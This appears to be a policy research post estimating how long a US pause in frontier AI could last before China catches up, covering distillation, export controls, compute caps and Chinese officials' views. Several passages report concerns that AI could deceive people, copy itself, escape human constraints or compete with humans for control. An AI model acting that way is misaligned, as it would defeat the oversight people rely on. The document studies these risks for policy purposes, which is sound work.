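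tilmanr and Schaeffer consider what would happen if Washington couldn't reach a deal with Beijing but American companies slowed down together anyway. The danger then depends on their division of China's ability into a homegrown part and an American one. In the American part they also count what researchers learn before they return to China, the help that Chinese labs get from using American models, and the training environments they buy, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring.

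### How long a pause would last

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is L months ahead and the rival normally makes one month of progress every month, a share s of which depends on the leader's new work. If the leader stops completely, the rival continues at a pace of 1 − s and catches up after L/(1 − s) months.

| Lead | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 16 |
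| 7 months | 7 | 9.3 | 14 | 28 |
| 12 months | 12 | 16 | 24 | 48 |

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment. A leader 7 months ahead that stopped completely would have a year only if s were at least 42%, and two years only if s were at least 71%. A cautious leader would also want to keep some of its lead, and restarting while still two months ahead would cut the 14 months in the table to 10.

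Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't create any more delay. At half speed, the 14 months become 28, but the leader makes 14 months of progress during them, so it ends up 14 months behind its original schedule, as it would after a full stop. But slowing down gives safety researchers newer models to study. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own.

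The share s is probably smaller than China's total dependence on the United States, since it covers only progress that needs new American work. If American labs stopped, a Chinese lab seven months behind could go on distilling American models already on sale, and smugglers would keep bringing in chips. If half of China's progress comes from the US, but only a fifth of China's progress would stop when American labs did, a 7-month lead would last less than nine months. It would last 14 months if the full half stopped, but to get closer to that, the US would also have to cut off access to its existing models and chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot and they think it is fixable, although attempts so far have had little success.

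Chinese labs might also speed up on their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how labs that are short of compute try to use it more efficiently, and those methods would keep working whatever American labs did. Some Chinese developers also hope to hand research over to AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If that worked, China would need less American help just as a pause was supposed to reduce that help.

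### How controls change the length of a pause

China's drive for self-reliance can shorten a US pause in two ways, by shrinking the US lead and by reducing the share of Chinese progress that depends on the US. If the lead fell from seven months to five and that share fell from 50% to 25%, the US could stop completely for less than seven months before China caught up, instead of 14. The pause would be more than seven months shorter, even though the lead had shrunk by only two.

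A lower s isn't always bad for the leader, however. Blocking distillation lowers s by taking away American help, but it doesn't make Chinese labs any faster on their own, so they fall further behind. The length of a pause depends on the lead divided by the rival's own pace. A chip control reduces that pace, but it may also provoke extra effort that raises it again.

Suppose the rival starts 7 months behind. Each month it makes half a month of progress on its own and another half with American help. A control cuts the progress it makes on its own by 30% and doesn't affect the rest. The table shows how far behind the rival is a year later, depending on how much its extra effort raises its reduced pace.

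| Policy and response | Lead, in months | Rival's own pace | Length of a full stop, in months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No control | 7.0 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| Control, no extra effort | 8.8 | 0.35 | 25.1 |
| Control, effort adds 20% | 8.0 | 0.42 | 19.0 |
| Control, effort adds 60% | 6.3 | 0.56 | 11.2 |

The rival's extra effort would have to raise its pace by about 43% to cancel the control's cut. If the effort raised its pace by 60%, the lead would be only three weeks shorter than without the control, but a pause would end nearly three months sooner.

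The control's direct effect will probably outweigh the response for the next few years, because Huawei can't meet the demand it already has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that AI will begin rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028, when SMIC will still be catching up and China will probably still rely on some smuggled chips. If rapid self-improvement began in the mid-2030s instead, the bottom row of the table would be a more realistic guide.

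### Slowing down without losing the lead

Parrack thinks the US could make time for safety work without using up its lead. Parrack proposes capping the compute that American labs use for research while letting them continue to sell and use AI. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. It could keep doing this for as long as its advantage in compute lasted.

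China might respond by moving compute from customers to research. It has room to do so, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) pointed out. But Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, an American lab could match that amount and the US would still have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China would.

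Chinese models have improved almost as fast as American ones since early 2025, which fits this argument poorly. Perhaps extra compute doesn't speed up research that much yet, or Chinese labs are keeping up with American help. If they would move at only 1/1.9 of the American pace without that help, about 47% of their progress comes from the US, and a 7-month lead would last about 13 months once all the help ended. Parrack acknowledges the problem, calling the lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of slowing down.

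Even if Chinese models caught up, the US could run about nine times as much AI as China. Parrack suggests using some of it to defend against Chinese attacks. That would help less if a Chinese lab lost control of its own system, so the date when China catches up still matters to anyone who fears that outcome.

### Whether a lead makes agreement easier

An agreement with China could provide more time for safety work than any plausible lead. If the US stopped and China only halved its pace, the US could pause for 28 months instead of 14, the same gain as doubling its lead. So a policy that extends the lead could reduce the total time available if it made an agreement less likely.

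Suppose a control would lengthen the pause the US could manage alone from 14 months to 19, but would cut the chance of a three-year joint slowdown from 30% to 10%. The expected time would be 20.6 months without the control and 20.7 months with it, so the two effects would roughly cancel out. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but five extra months would clearly be worth a modest loss of trust, though not the loss of a likely deal.

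Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that racing already hinders cooperation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules, believing that every extra month of speed outweighs any risk the rules would prevent. The same thinking reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". The paper adds that the time gained doesn't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those percentages come from an earlier edition of Stanford's AI Index and are a poor guide to how far ahead the US is on hard problems. But the argument about safety doesn't depend on them, because a government that believes it can never spare a month has no time for safety work, however far ahead it is.

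Deregulation is only one way of seeking a lead. In November, Amodei instead proposed compulsory testing, evaluators inside AI companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also wants Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with his answer to worries about China, which is that the US has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Abiri's objections to deregulation don't apply to this combination, but it could still fail if Beijing refused to discuss safety with a country that was restricting its access to chips.

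Anthropic thinks the US is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it keeps a large advantage. This makes some sense, because a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to want it stopped. However, a joint slowdown would also keep China in second place, and China would have to trust a leader with several times its compute not to race ahead as soon as the agreement ended. The US would also have less reason to make concessions the further ahead it was.

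In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that there is no single finish line. The US might stay ahead in advanced models and AI services while China led in robots, factories and cheap AI for the rest of the world. He wants the US to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared risks. Kahl still sees a danger in selling China high-end chips, so his disagreement with Amodei is mostly about whether either country can win outright. If he is right, a US government that waited for a commanding lead across the board before negotiating might never negotiate.

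### How Chinese officials see the risk and the race

Chinese officials are planning for a possible loss of human control over AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern to a 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

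An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

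The same essay criticises certain countries for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls. 青原 says such behaviour erodes trust between the major powers and delays cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Beijing had reacted similarly to Amodei's September proposal, treating it as part of a plan for American hegemony. This is evidence that controls make talks harder, but it is not very strong, because Beijing wants the controls lifted and would have reason to blame them even if they made no difference.

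The two governments' actions in November suggest that controls and talks can coexist. Trump and Xi met three days after Washington announced its rule on renting chips, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. In September, the White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But China's record of the November meeting gave few details, and neither a hotline nor unspecified guardrails would oblige anyone to slow down.

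How fast China would move during an American pause depends partly on what it wants from AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. If so, China might not put all its resources into overtaking the paused American labs. China might also give up less in a deal than Washington assumes, because limits on the most advanced research would still let its factories and hospitals use AI.

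However, officials who see AI mainly as a tool for industry may also see less need to slow down. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of expert essays in another Party journal, 红旗文稿, Yang Jianlei calls AI a production tool without independent consciousness and dismisses panic about machines replacing people. Yang also writes that outside pressure often stimulates innovation, which critics of the controls also say, but admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips.

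Chinese labs don't all share the government's priorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, as Chan acknowledges, and jacquesthibs found that leaders of Chinese labs openly discuss AI that improves itself. If American labs paused, Beijing would have to decide whether to hold its own labs back, and it might start racing once it had a chance to win, even if it hadn't been racing before.

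American progress could also change China's position. In September the Chinese state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security, The Straits Times reported. Fear of American models could lead Beijing to negotiate, or it could convince Beijing that China needs equally powerful models. In the second case, a bigger American lead would leave less time to pause for safety work.

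Even if Beijing were willing to cooperate, it might move too slowly. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up to the November essay, proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and using successful projects to build trust. Chan suggests cooperation more directly related to frontier AI, with common safety protocols and a way to share information about suspicious use, because criminals could combine American and Chinese models to get around either country's safeguards.

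A joint slowdown would need more than that, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. Amodei wants independent monitors placed inside AI companies. China hasn't proposed this, although its standards allow for outside safety assessments. IFP recommends using the existing AI dialogue between the two governments to draft guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and prepare ways to verify them. If negotiators leave that work until cooperation on disaster relief has built enough trust, a 7-month lead could run out before they begin.
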